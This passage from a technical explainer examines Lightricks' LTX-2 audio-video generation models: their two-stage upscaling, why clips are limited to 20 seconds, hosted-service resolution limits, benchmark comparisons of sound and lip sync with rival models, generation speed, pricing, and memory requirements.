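With 40 steps and all three kinds of guidance, the first stage needs 160 transformer runs. The three runs in the second stage take about as much arithmetic as 30 runs at the lower resolution. Generating a 20-second 1080p clip in a single stage would need 160 runs at the higher resolution, or about eight times as much arithmetic as the two stages together. Using two stages saves less with the distilled model, which needs only eight runs in the first stage, so the three runs at full resolution account for almost 80 percent of the arithmetic.

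Lightricks says the distilled program's second stage has four steps, while Hugging Face's version has three. Lightricks probably counted noise levels, since three steps require four levels, including the final zero.

Hugging Face's documentation also has conflicting instructions about size. The general instructions are to generate the first stage "at the target resolution" and then upscale it by two. The LTX-2.5 section correctly gives half the target resolution for the first stage. Someone who wants 1080p and follows the general instructions would get a 4K clip instead. For a 20-second clip, the second stage would then need about 13 times as much arithmetic as at 1080p.

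Decoding also needs a lot of memory, since 481 frames at 1920 by 1088 contain about 3 billion colour values. Hugging Face recommends decoding in tiles. Tiling is less risky here than in the transformer, because LTX-2's convolutional decoder adds no random noise and so doesn't generate a different texture for each tile.

The two-stage method has changed little in the later models. Lightricks added an upscaler for LTX-2.3 that enlarges the picture by a factor of 1.5 instead of 2. The company says in *LTX 2.5* that LTX-2.5 still needs LTX-2.3's upscalers, which suggests that the two versions have compatible video latents.

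The same page says LTX-2.5 no longer locks "every scene to one compression rate". This may refer to the diffusion decoder rather than the latents, since the size rules haven't changed and Hugging Face's code calculates the number of frames from a fixed ratio. If the compression of the latents did vary, a still shot might need fewer tokens than a car chase.

### What happens to the sound in the second stage

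The second stage can change the sound as well as the picture, because the program adds noise to both. The more noise it adds, the less of the first-stage result remains. The three steps are probably the last three in the distilled model's schedule, which start at a noise level of 0.909. In that case, the audio latents at the start of the second stage are 9 percent first-stage sound and 91 percent noise.

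At that level, averaging over 100 tokens reduces the noise to about the strength of the remaining signal. A group of 100 video tokens could be a block of 5 by 5 tokens over four latent frames, while 100 audio tokens cover four seconds. The network can also use patterns across the 128 numbers within a token, so this estimate understates how much of the original timing survives. Even so, the program may regenerate much of the voice.

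This lets the voice and lips adjust to each other again at full resolution, where the mouth covers more tokens. But the second stage doesn't use cross-modal guidance, even though lip movements are clearest at that resolution. It may also change a voice the user liked in the first stage. One solution would be to keep the audio latents fixed, as the program for making a video from a recording already does.

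### Which sizes and lengths the hosted service allows

The paper describes 1080p and doesn't mention 4K, but LTX advertises "4K video with synchronized sound" from its paid service. That service has generated 4K clips with every version of the model, but only up to 10 seconds long. An early version of LTX's *Supported Models* lists the limits for the January model, and LTX's current documentation lists those for LTX-2.5.

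| Model and tier | Up to 20 seconds | Up to 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| LTX-2 Fast | 1080p at 25 fps | 1080p at 50 fps; 1440p and 4K at 25 or 50 fps |
| LTX-2 Pro | None | 1080p, 1440p and 4K at 25 or 50 fps |
| LTX-2.5 Fast | 720p and 1080p at 24 or 25 fps | 720p and 1080p at 48 or 50 fps; 1440p and 4K at all four rates |
| LTX-2.5 Pro | None | 720p to 4K at all four rates |

LTX-2.3's Fast tier has the same 20-second limit, which also applies only at 720p and 1080p. Each advertised maximum is available, but a customer could never get 4K and 20 seconds in one generation. In the Fast tier, choosing either 4K or 50 frames per second halves the maximum length.

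The number of frames doesn't explain these limits. A 10-second clip at 50 frames per second and a 20-second clip at 25 both have 500 frames, and so the same number of video tokens. The Fast tier allows both at 1080p but only the 10-second clip at 4K. Perhaps the service generates 25 frames per second and doubles the rate afterwards, in which case the 10-second clip would take less compute. LTX may also have found that long 4K clips look worse.

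The Pro tier's 10-second limit isn't a limit of the model either. In August 2026, LTX announced that LTX-2.3 Pro would generate video to fit recordings of up to 20 seconds at 720p or 1080p, and up to 10 seconds at 1440p or 4K. LTX doesn't offer 20-second videos on the Pro tier when the prompt is text alone.

LTX doesn't explain how the service produces 4K, but the price is a weak clue. According to LTX's *Supported resolutions, frame rates, and durations for the API*, 4K costs four times as much per second as 1080p at the same tier, and has four times as many pixels. By the count above, running the transformer on a whole 10-second clip at 25 frames per second takes about 12 times as much arithmetic at 4K as at 1080p. With tiles of a fixed size, it would take about four times as much. The price therefore fits tiling, or another form of upscaling, better than full-frame generation, but companies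 don't always set prices according to cost.

Since November 10, 2026, the service has also had a separate upscaler that enlarges existing videos to 1080p, 4K or 8K and keeps their sound. Customers could therefore generate a 20-second video at 1080p and then upscale it to 4K, if the upscaler accepts clips of that length.

### 4K with the open weights

The service's table doesn't apply to someone who runs the weights at home. The size rules allow 3840 by 2176 pixels, and the main practical limit is memory. But the published two-stage examples for the open weights produce smaller videos. One in *LTX 2.5* upscales from 960 by 544 to 1920 by 1088, and one in Hugging Face's documentation ends at 1536 by 1024. *LTX 2.5 Diffusers*, a recipe for the model-serving software vLLM, also uses 1920 by 1088, with 121 frames.

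A five-second clip is a more realistic target for 4K than a 20-second one. At 121 frames, it has 130,560 video tokens, about as many as a 20-second clip at 1080p. A computer that can run the second stage for either clip should be able to run it for the other, although the 4K picture may be worse for reasons other than memory.

One of those reasons is how the transformer marks positions. The copy of Lightricks' code on Hugging Face divides time positions by 20 and height and width positions by 2,048 before it computes the rotation angles. For a maximum $P$, it converts a position $p$ to

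$$\frac{2p}{P}-1$$

which runs from −1 to 1 as $p$ goes from 0 to $P$. The height and width positions are in pixels, because the program multiplies each latent position by 32. A 1080p picture is 1,920 pixels wide and fits within the range. At 1440p the width is 2,560 pixels, and at 4K it is 3,840.

Going beyond the range doesn't cause an error, but it makes some positions ambiguous. The slowest pair of numbers in a query or key makes a full turn every 4,096 pixels, so its rotation is the same for a token 3,000 pixels to the right as for one 1,096 pixels to the left. Faster pairs already repeat over shorter distances, and the transformer can combine them to resolve the ambiguity, but only if training has prepared it for such distances. Lightricks hasn't published the sizes of the training clips.

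Tiles would avoid this problem because each one can stay within 2,048 pixels. That may be another reason the paper uses them. The same limit may also explain why the service allows 20-second videos only at sizes within it. LTX gives neither reason, so both are guesses.

### Why the limit is 20 seconds

The maximum of 20 in the position code is in seconds, not tokens, like all of LTX-2's time positions. The published configuration has the same maximum for audio, where 20 tokens would cover less than a second of sound.

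This matches the paper's maximum clip length, the longest setting in the service and the default maximum in Hugging Face's software. Lightricks most likely designed and trained LTX-2 for clips of up to about 20 seconds, but the paper doesn't connect the limit with the position code or give the lengths of the training clips.

The slowest time pair takes 40 seconds to complete a turn, so in a clip of less than 20 seconds it gives every time difference, forwards or backwards, its own rotation. In a longer clip, it gives a token 25 seconds later the same rotation as one 15 seconds earlier. The tokens for the woman's coat at the end of the clip might then draw on the wrong part of the beginning.

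The software can generate videos longer than 481 frames. *LTX-2 Video Generator*, a user's modified copy of Lightricks' software, gives settings for a 609-frame video, or about 25 seconds at 24 frames per second, on a graphics processor with 24 gigabytes of memory. These settings don't show that the result is good.

HaCohen and colleagues warn that clips longer than roughly 20 seconds can suffer from "temporal drift, degraded synchronization, or reduced scene diversity". Temporal drift is a gradual change in features that should stay the same, such as a face or the lighting. The paper gives no measurements, so we can't tell whether quality falls suddenly at 20 seconds or declines slowly. Users quoted in *LTX Video 2* suggest a slow decline. According to the digest, the official recommendation is 10 seconds or less, 20 works for some people, and quality degrades at 30 or more.

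The loss of synchronization is harder to explain than the drift, because the rotation between picture and sound depends only on time differences, and the gap between a closing mouth and its *b* is as short at second 28 as at second 3. Attention, however, divides its weight among all the tokens in the clip; if only nearby tokens mattered, lip movements should stay synchronized. A 30-second clip has about 750 audio tokens, compared with 500 in a 20-second clip, and some are separated from the picture by time differences that probably never occurred in training. These distant sounds could take weight away from the right syllable. Self-attention within each stream has the same problem, so the picture or the voice may already have deteriorated before the two streams exchange information.

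### Extending a finished clip

A user can generate a longer video in sections. The program keeps the latents from the end of the existing clip and generates new ones after them, so no single run has to exceed 20 seconds. With a four-second overlap, each new 20-second section would add 16 seconds, and four generations would be enough for a minute.

Extension avoids positions beyond 20 seconds, but each run has access only to its own section. Suppose the woman at the bus stop puts a red umbrella behind the bench at second 5, and the next section begins at second 16. The new run can't recover the umbrella's colour from the clip, so the user would have to include it in the prompt. Small errors also accumulate, because a slightly altered face at the end of one section becomes the reference for the next.

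Extending a clip requires preserving some of its sound as well as its picture. Hugging Face's documentation includes a program that can keep supplied video frames at a chosen point and generate the rest, but its examples supply no audio. Extending the clip that way would generate a new voice for the woman, guided only by her appearance and the prompt. Preserving the last few seconds of audio latents as well would give the transformer a sample of her voice to continue.

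For videos longer than 10 seconds at a high resolution such as 4K, LTX recommends chaining clips with the service's Extend function, which requires several generations. Extend isn't available with the newest model. According to the current version of LTX's *Supported Models*, only LTX-2.3 Pro has it.

LTX-2.5 can generate a clip with several shots. According to LTX, characters, voices and lighting stay the same across the cuts. This could make 20 seconds more useful for telling a story than a clip that stays on one scene, but it doesn't raise the maximum length.

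### Doubling the frame rate

LTX-2's temporal upscaler raises the frame rate by doubling the number of latent frames after the first. A 20-second clip would go from 61 latent frames to 121, and from 481 video frames to 961. The clip still lasts 20 seconds if it plays at 48 frames per second instead of 24, and the sound needs no change.

Playing the new frames at 24 per second would make the clip last 40 seconds, but it would be in slow motion and the soundtrack would be half as long as the video. The temporal upscaler therefore can't be used to exceed the length limit.

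It could save a lot of computation, because the program would generate only half as many frames in the first stage. Lightricks' model card says multi-stage programs use it, but the repository's instructions say it "will be required for future pipeline implementations", and none of the eight listed programs appears to use it yet. Users can already generate at 50 frames per second directly, but the model then has to process about twice as many video tokens from the start.

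### Automatic length in LTX-2.5

The earlier models need a fixed clip length, and Hugging Face's software defaults to 121 frames, or about five seconds. If the woman's line takes eight seconds at a natural pace, it will be rushed or cut off in a clip that short.

LTX-2.5's duration predictor can avoid this by matching the length to the prompt. By default, the program limits the length to between 1 and 20 seconds. At 24 frames per second, permitted lengths are a third of a second apart. Users can change the limits or set the number of frames themselves.

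In the paid service, the predicted length can't exceed the maximum for the chosen resolution and frame rate. A prompt with 15 seconds of dialogue could therefore get a long enough clip at 1080p, but at 4K the clip would stop at 10 seconds. Customers pay only for the length they receive, but prepaid customers must have enough credit for the longest possible clip because the length isn't known in advance.

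### How 20 seconds compares with other models

In January 2026, HaCohen and colleagues listed these maximum lengths for rivals:

| Model | Maximum in seconds |
|---|---|
| LTX-2 | 20 |
| Sora 2 | 16 |
| Veo 3 | 12 |
| Ovi | 10 |
| Wan 2.5 | 10 |

The figure for Ovi is generous, since Low and colleagues describe five-second clips in their paper.

LTX-2's lead in clip length depends on how it is run. Users who run the weights locally can generate the full 20 seconds, as could Fast tier customers at 1080p and 25 frames per second. In the Pro tier, or at 4K, the limit was 10 seconds, the same as for Ovi and Wan 2.5 and shorter than for Sora 2 and Veo 3.

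The table is also almost a year old, so it is a poor guide to the models that LTX-2.5 competes with now. Lightricks' maximum was still 20 seconds in November 2026, after two new versions. A rival that has since raised its limit from 16 seconds to more than 20 would now have the higher maximum.

Maximum length is a crude measure. A model that produces 10 coherent seconds and extends them well may be more useful than one that produces 20 seconds in which a character's face changes. HaCohen and colleagues compare only maximum lengths, not how well each model keeps a character, a voice and their synchronization stable to the end of its longest clip.

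## How good and how fast the results are

HaCohen and colleagues support their claims about LTX-2's quality mainly with a preference study. Participants judged clips on visual realism, sound quality and how well the sound matched the picture. They report that LTX-2 "significantly outperforms" open models such as Ovi and scores about as well as Veo 3 and Sora 2.

The paper gives no sample size, win rates or prompts for this study, so "comparable" could cover a wide range of results. If people preferred LTX-2 to Veo 3 in 42 of 100 comparisons, the difference from an even split could be chance, but LTX-2 could also be clearly the weaker model. The results also depend on the prompts. If each clip had only one speaker, for example, the study would miss the model's tendency to give lines to the wrong character.

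### Leaderboard ranks with and without sound

Public rankings allow a partial check. For rankings such as Artificial Analysis' *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*, people watch two clips made from the same prompt and choose one without knowing which models made them. The company turns these choices into Elo ratings, as in chess. On the usual Elo scale, the chance that model A beats model B depends on the difference between their ratings:

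$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

A lead of 100 points means winning about 64 percent of the time.

On November 6, 2025, LTX-2 ranked third for videos made from an image and fourth for videos made from text, ahead of Sora 2 Pro. Voters judged only the picture, so HaCohen and colleagues correctly list these ranks under video-only benchmarks. In a press release a day earlier, LTX had called the results preliminary and credited third place to LTX-2 Pro.

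LTX-2 did much worse with sound. In mid-2026, Artificial Analysis ranked its Fast tier 21st and its Pro tier 22nd of 23 models that generate video with sound from text, with ratings of 929 and 904. LTX-2 Pro was then first among open models on the company's ranking for silent video. Sora 2 Pro, from September 2025, had a rating of 1,072 with sound. By the rating formula, LTX-2 Fast would win about 30 percent of comparisons with it. That is hard to reconcile with the "comparable" results in Lightricks' study, although the versions and settings may have differed.

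LTX-2.3 appears to have improved mainly in sound, judging by the same page. The Fast tiers of LTX-2 and LTX-2.3 scored almost the same in the ranking without sound, at 1,130 and 1,125. With sound, LTX-2.3 Fast led by 47 points, enough to win about 57 percent of comparisons.

By late November 2026, the January model no longer appeared among the open models in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-T2V v2.1 (Open Weights)*, which covers text to video, or in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-I2V v2.1 (Open Weights)*, which covers image to video. Both rankings include sound:

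| Model | Text to video | Image to video |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax H3 | 1,159 | 1,133 |
| LTX-2.5 Fast | 939 | 912 |
| LTX-2.5 Pro | 938 | 911 |
| LTX-2.3 Pro | 885 | 840 |
| LTX-2.3 Fast | 836 | 832 |

LTX-2.5 takes third and fourth place in both rankings, behind MiniMax H3 and one other model. The gap to H3 implies that voters would prefer H3 almost four times out of five. LTX ranks lower when closed models are included. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-I2V v1.1* in October, the entries whose prices and release months match LTX-2.5 and LTX-2.3 took four of the last five places among 23 models.

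### How well sounds match visible events

A rating for a whole clip doesn't show whether voters disliked the picture, the voice or the timing. Most benchmarks measure timing with Synchformer, a network that estimates how many seconds the sound is ahead of or behind the picture. *AVGen-Bench* (Zhou, Lai and colleagues, 2026) applied it to clips from twelve systems, using 235 prompts for such things as film trailers, cooking tutorials and chemistry experiments. The LTX clips were ten seconds long at 720p. The table shows six of the systems, with the other main scores for sound and speech. Lower is better in the first two columns, and higher is better in the rest.

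| System | Timing error (seconds) | Lip error (frames) | Speech | Sound quality | Follows prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3.1 Fast | 0.21 | 2.39 | 94.5 | 6.64 | 86.3 |
| Sora 2 | 0.25 | 4.50 | 88.6 | 5.91 | 88.9 |
| LTX-2.3 | 0.36 | 2.00 | 86.7 | 7.11 | 65.2 |
| LTX-2 | 0.23 | 4.76 | 87.1 | 6.84 | 66.6 |
| Ovi | 0.37 | 5.40 | 76.5 | 6.31 | 57.5 |
| Wan 2.2, then HunyuanVideo-Foley | 0.23 | 5.38 | 53.4 | 6.60 | 60.6 |

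On timing, LTX-2 is about level with Veo 3.1, Sora 2 and the last system, a pipeline in which Wan 2.2 makes a silent video and a second model adds the sound. *MOVA* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar pipeline that combined Wan 2.1 with the sound model MMAudio. That pipeline did better than LTX-2, with a Synchformer error of 0.26, compared with 0.45 for LTX-2 and 0.52 for Ovi. MMAudio uses Synchformer's features to time its sounds, which may give it an advantage on this measure. Still, neither test supports the idea that generating picture and sound together improves the timing of sounds in general. The advantage of generating them together is in speech, which these pipelines can't produce intelligibly.

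LTX-2's error was 0.23 seconds in one test and 0.45 in the other, which shows how much the result depends on the prompts. Ranks also vary between tests. LTX-2.3 is ninth of twelve in the test by Zhou and colleagues but third of twelve on the same kind of measure in a later benchmark, *CAST-Bench* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2026). None of the three tables includes real footage, so it's unclear how much of each error comes from Synchformer itself.

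Sharma and Tapadiya (2026), in *What Do Audio-Visual Synchronization Metrics Actually Measure?*, tested the synchronization measures by damaging the sound of 75 real, well-synchronized clips by increasing amounts and checking whether each measure gave worse scores as the damage grew. A result of 1 means the scores always got worse with more damage, and 0 means the scores and the damage were unrelated.

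| Measure | Sound shifted in time | Sound cut up and shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Synchformer | 0.84 | 0.27 |
| JavisScore | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| AV-Align | 0.21 | 0.01 |
| ImageBind | 0.16 | 0.38 |

Synchformer is clearly the best at detecting a constant delay but poor at detecting sounds in the wrong order. AV-Align, which matches bursts of movement to the starts of sounds, barely works. Guan and colleagues used AV-Align to measure timing in their BridgeDiT experiment, so the small lead for cross-attention in both directions is even weaker evidence than it seemed.

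ImageBind measures whether a sound suits a picture in general, such as barking with a dog. *AVBench* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found that it was right 49.9 percent of the time when distinguishing matched clips from subtly mismatched ones, no better than chance. Yu and colleagues report a higher ImageBind score for LTX-2 than for Ovi (0.213 against 0.190), but the higher score is almost no evidence of better timing.

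None of these measures checks whether the sound has a plausible cause. *Beyond Time Shifts* (2026) introduces a language model adapted to judge this, along with 185 prompts about physical events. It ranks Sora 2 and Veo 3.1 highest of six models, with a gap between them and LTX-2. The two results can both be right, because a video of a glass shattering with a dull thud at exactly the right moment would score well with Synchformer and badly with the adapted language model.

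### Lip movements

Benchmarks usually measure lip movements with SyncNet, an older network that compares the mouth with the speech at a range of time offsets. The best-fitting offset is the lip error in frames. In the test by Zhou and colleagues, LTX-2's error averaged 4.76 frames, or about a fifth of a second. This was slightly smaller than Ovi's error and twice as large as Veo 3.1 Fast's. Zhou and colleagues consider an error of more than two frames enough to break the illusion that a person is speaking. LTX-2.3 had the smallest error of all twelve systems, at 2.00 frames.

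Liu and colleagues scored lip sync on the 439 single-shot prompts in their set of 900. Lower is better for the offset and higher for the other measures.

| Model | Lip offset | Lip match | Correct lines | Speaker match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax H3 | 1.24 | 4.74 | 0.927 | 7.56 |
| Seedance 2.5 | 2.59 | 4.39 | 0.915 | 7.96 |
| Veo 3.1 | 0.83 | 4.41 | 0.700 | 6.80 |
| LTX-2.3 | 1.11 | 5.09 | 0.887 | 7.86 |
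| LTX-2.5 | 3.15 | 3.77 | 0.887 | 7.56 |
| Ovi | 3.41 | 4.56 | 0.512 | 6.16 |

LTX-2.3 has the best lip match of all twelve models. LTX-2.5 is much worse on both lip measures, although voters in the public rankings prefer it. Either voters care more about its better picture and sound than about lip match, or many of the clips they vote on don't show anyone speaking.

The two lip measures miss different errors. The offset captures only delay, so a mouth that opens and closes at the right times but forms the wrong shapes can score well. The measures of fit normally use the best offset, so a voice that is consistently late can still score well. The measures of fit can also disagree with each other. Yu and colleagues report that LTX-2 does better than Ovi on the distance between mouth and speech (7.26 against 7.47, lower is better) but worse on confidence, which measures how clearly the best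 offset stands out (6.11 against 6.38, higher is better).

A model can score well on lip movement and still get the words wrong. Yang and colleagues tested five models, none of them from Lightricks, and Kling 2.6 had the best lip movements on ordinary prompts but the least accurate speech.

HaCohen and colleagues say cross-modal guidance helps but give no figures for its benefit. Yu and colleagues do, for a similar setting in their own model, MOVA. Raising it from 1, where it is off, to 3.5 reduced the Synchformer error from 0.475 to 0.351 and raised lip-sync confidence from 6.28 to 7.80. But errors in scenes with several speakers rose from 0.177 to 0.247, and the estimated speech quality fell slightly. In a separate comparison at 720p, people liked the clips with stronger guidance slightly less. If LTX-2 behaves the same way, its recommended setting of 3 may improve lip sync but increase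 errors in scenes with several speakers.

### Words, voices and other sounds

LTX scores well when speech recognition software checks the spoken words against the script. In the test by Liu and colleagues, LTX-2.3 and LTX-2.5 tied for third place, well ahead of Veo 3.1. But a transcript doesn't show whether a voice sounds natural, and the software makes mistakes, especially with unusual accents.

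SII-GAIR and Sand.ai (2026) report less favorable results for LTX-2.3 in *Speed by Simplicity*, which presents their rival model, daVinci-MagiHuman. In their test of talking people, LTX-2.3 got 19.2 percent of words wrong, compared with 40.5 percent for Ovi 1.1 and 14.6 percent for daVinci-MagiHuman. Ten people also each compared a hundred pairs of clips from LTX-2.3 and daVinci-MagiHuman. They preferred daVinci-MagiHuman 60.9 percent of the time and LTX-2.3 21.9 percent, with the rest ties.

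Liu and colleagues, who have no competing model, found instead that LTX-2.3 beat daVinci-MagiHuman on correct lines (0.887 against 0.843) and overall (73.6 against 67.7). Their prompts include animals, instruments and background sounds, while daVinci-MagiHuman specialises in people. Developers tend to test what their model is good at, so Lightricks' own preference study deserves caution too.

Zhou and colleagues measured sound quality with a network that predicts how listeners would rate the production of a recording. LTX-2 scored 6.84, higher than Veo 3.1 Fast and Sora 2. The score mostly reflects a lack of noise and distortion, so a soundtrack with clear speech but no rain would lose few points, even if the prompt asked for rain.

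In tests by Yu and colleagues, LTX-2 scored higher than Ovi on estimated speech quality (3.64 against 3.52). But it had the lowest score of any system they tested on a measure of how varied and recognisable the sounds are, speech or not (3.07 against Ovi's 3.68). They also mention "electronic artifacts" in its audio. These results fit Lightricks' warning that LTX-2's audio is weaker when there is no speech.

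Further training can improve the sound without changing the architecture. *AV-GRPO* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised LTX-2.3's audio quality from 5.10 to 5.80, while the picture score barely changed. In *VA-Judger* (2026), LTX-2's audio quality rose from 4.77 to 5.61 after further training guided by a reward model trained on human preferences. Twenty people then chose among three versions of each of 200 clips. They picked the new version 62 percent of the time, a version trained by another method 28 percent, and the original LTX-2 10 percent.

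Training against automatic scores can produce clips that score better without sounding much better to listeners, but the votes make that an unlikely explanation for the second result. The narrow audio stream and the compressed audio latents therefore weren't the only limits on the January model, and better training could have improved its quality considerably.

### Why one step is 18 times faster than Wan's

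HaCohen and colleagues timed a single denoising step on an H100 graphics processor, for 121 frames at 720p and without guidance. LTX-2 took 1.22 seconds, while Wan 2.2-14B took 22.30 seconds, about 18 times as long, even though Wan makes only silent video and its transformer is about the size of LTX-2's video stream.

The difference in the number of tokens is enough to explain the gap. Because LTX-2 needs multiples of 32, take a picture of 1280 by 704 pixels. One of its tokens covers 32 by 32 pixels over eight frames. A Wan token covers 16 by 16 pixels over four frames:

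$$\text{LTX-2: }40\times22\times16=14{,}080\qquad\text{Wan: }80\times45\times31=111{,}600$$

MOVA provides a rough check on Wan's compression because its video half started from the same Wan model. Yu and colleagues put an eight-second 720p clip at about 160,000 tokens, while the same calculation based on Wan's compression gives 176,400.

Wan therefore has eight times as many tokens and 63 times as many pairs in self-attention. For a transformer as wide as LTX-2's video stream, comparing pairs adds $N/32{,}768$ to the rest of the arithmetic, which is 43 percent for LTX-2 and 341 percent for Wan. If the two transformers are otherwise alike, the ratio of their total arithmetic is

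$$\frac{111{,}600\times(1+3.41)}{14{,}080\times(1+0.43)}\approx24$$

LTX-2's audio stream and cross-modal layers reduce this ratio to about 22. The measured ratio of 18 is slightly lower, perhaps because a smaller job uses the processor less efficiently. The speed therefore comes from the video VAE, not from the unequal streams. HaCohen and colleagues are right that the gap widens for larger and longer clips, since the ratio moves towards 63 as pairwise work accounts for more of the computation.

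Comparing speed with Wan 2.2-14B favors LTX-2 because Wan's tokens are so small. Ovi would be a more informative comparison because it also produces sound and has much larger tokens, but HaCohen and colleagues report no timing for it.

### From one step to a finished clip

A finished clip needs many runs of the transformer. For the same 121 frames, about five seconds of video, the times on an H100 would be:

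| Settings | Transformer runs | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Distilled, 8 steps | 8 | 10 |
| 40 steps without guidance | 40 | 49 |
| 40 steps with text guidance | 80 | 98 |
| 40 steps with text and cross-modal guidance | 120 | 146 |
| 40 steps with all three kinds | 160 | 195 |

HaCohen and colleagues timed the model without guidance but used two kinds of guidance for their results, so the reported speed and quality come from different settings.

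The two-stage method recovers much of this. At half the width and height, a run takes roughly a fifth of the arithmetic. If time scales with arithmetic, the full model with all three kinds of guidance would need about 40 seconds for a 720p clip, and the distilled model about 6. Encoding the prompt, enlarging the latents and decoding the result would add to both times.

These estimates make the company's early speed claim plausible. Lightricks said in October 2025 that LTX-2 could make a six-second clip in as little as five seconds, according to SiliconANGLE's *Lightricks hits the accelerator, generating video clips in just five seconds* (2025). The article compares this with one to two minutes for Sora 2, but the Sora 2 figure is the standard processing time of an online service, which may include waiting for a free machine.

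LTX-2.5 can generate a video faster than it plays. It makes a ten-second 720p clip from an image in 6.8 seconds on two of NVIDIA's newer GB200 processors, according to *LTX releases LTX-2.5* (van Weelie, 2026). SII-GAIR and Sand.ai measured 38.4 seconds for a five-second 1080p clip from their competing distilled model on one H100, including 5.8 seconds for decoding. By the same scaling as before, LTX-2's distilled two-stage program would spend about 17 seconds in the transformer on such a clip, compared with 32.6 seconds for the competing model, but nobody has published a test of the two on the same machine.

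HaCohen and colleagues also claim results comparable to closed models "at a fraction of their computational cost". The companies behind those models don't publish comparable figures, so price is the nearest substitute. In mid-2026, Artificial Analysis listed one minute of video at $2.40 for LTX-2 Fast, $6 for Sora 2, $24 for Veo 3.1 and $30 for Sora 2 Pro. LTX-2 was far cheaper, although companies can sell below or well above cost. Its price advantage had shrunk by November, when a minute of LTX-2.5 Fast cost $7.80 and a minute of MiniMax H3, which voters much prefer, cost $4.80 at a lower resolution.

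### Running it on a home computer

People who run LTX-2 themselves need a lot of memory. Its transformer takes up 38 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, more than any consumer graphics card holds. At 8 bits it needs 19 gigabytes, and at 4 bits about 10. The clip's data take additional memory, which grows with the clip's size and length. The text encoder needs memory too, but the program can remove it from memory before denoising begins.

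Open Source For You lists a minimum of 16 gigabytes of graphics memory for LTX-2.5, depending on the version. The model's transformer takes up about 22 gigabytes at 8-bit precision, so a 16-gigabyte card would need either lower precision or a program that keeps part of the model in the computer's main memory, which slows generation. Runpod, a company that rents out graphics processors, recommends at least a 32-gigabyte RTX 5090 in its guide *LTX 2.5*. The H100 timings therefore don't show how fast generation will be for most home users.

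### Where clips go wrong

Yu and colleagues measured a problem similar to the speaker mix-ups that HaCohen and colleagues report. Software separated the voices in each clip, transcribed what each one said, and compared the result with the script. LTX-2 had an error rate of 22 percent, compared with 44 percent for Ovi and 15 percent for MOVA at 720p.

This figure probably misses some of the most important mistakes. The measure uses only the sound, and it counts errors under whichever assignment of voices to scripted speakers gives the fewest. If two characters swapped all their lines, the swap would not count as an error as long as each voice said a consistent set. The measure also counts ordinary mispronunciations, which have nothing to do with who is speaking.

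Other models have this problem too. *MTAVG-Bench* (2026) sorts thousands of failures in generated conversations. Bad lip movements are the most common kind, followed by mistakes in turn-taking and then lines from the wrong speaker. The problem gets worse when a video has cuts. Seedance 2.5 has one of the best speaker scores in the test by Liu and colleagues, but its score falls from 7.96 to 6.32 when the prompts ask for several shots.

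Much less is known about how results differ between languages. HaCohen and colleagues warn that speech in languages with little training data may also match the picture less well, but they give no scores by language. Liu and colleagues included nine languages, but 79 of their 100 speech prompts are in English or Chinese. The other seven languages average three prompts each, too few to show whether LTX-2.3 speaks Korean, for example, worse than English.

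Zhou and colleagues found that LTX-2 also often produces gibberish when a prompt calls for speech without giving the words, such as a request for a news presenter. This is likely because the training captions contained exact transcripts, so the model got little training in composing speech. Users can avoid the problem by writing the lines or letting the prompt enhancer write them.

Music has no such remedy. When Zhou and colleagues requested particular notes, scales and chords, LTX-2 scored 5.75 out of 100. That was still the third-best result of the twelve systems, because all of them play notes almost at random. Zhou and colleagues also found that models tend to drop sounds when a prompt includes several at once, such as music, footsteps and speech, and that open models fail to follow complex instructions more often than closed ones. The bus stop clip, with a voice over rain, is easier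 than these cases.
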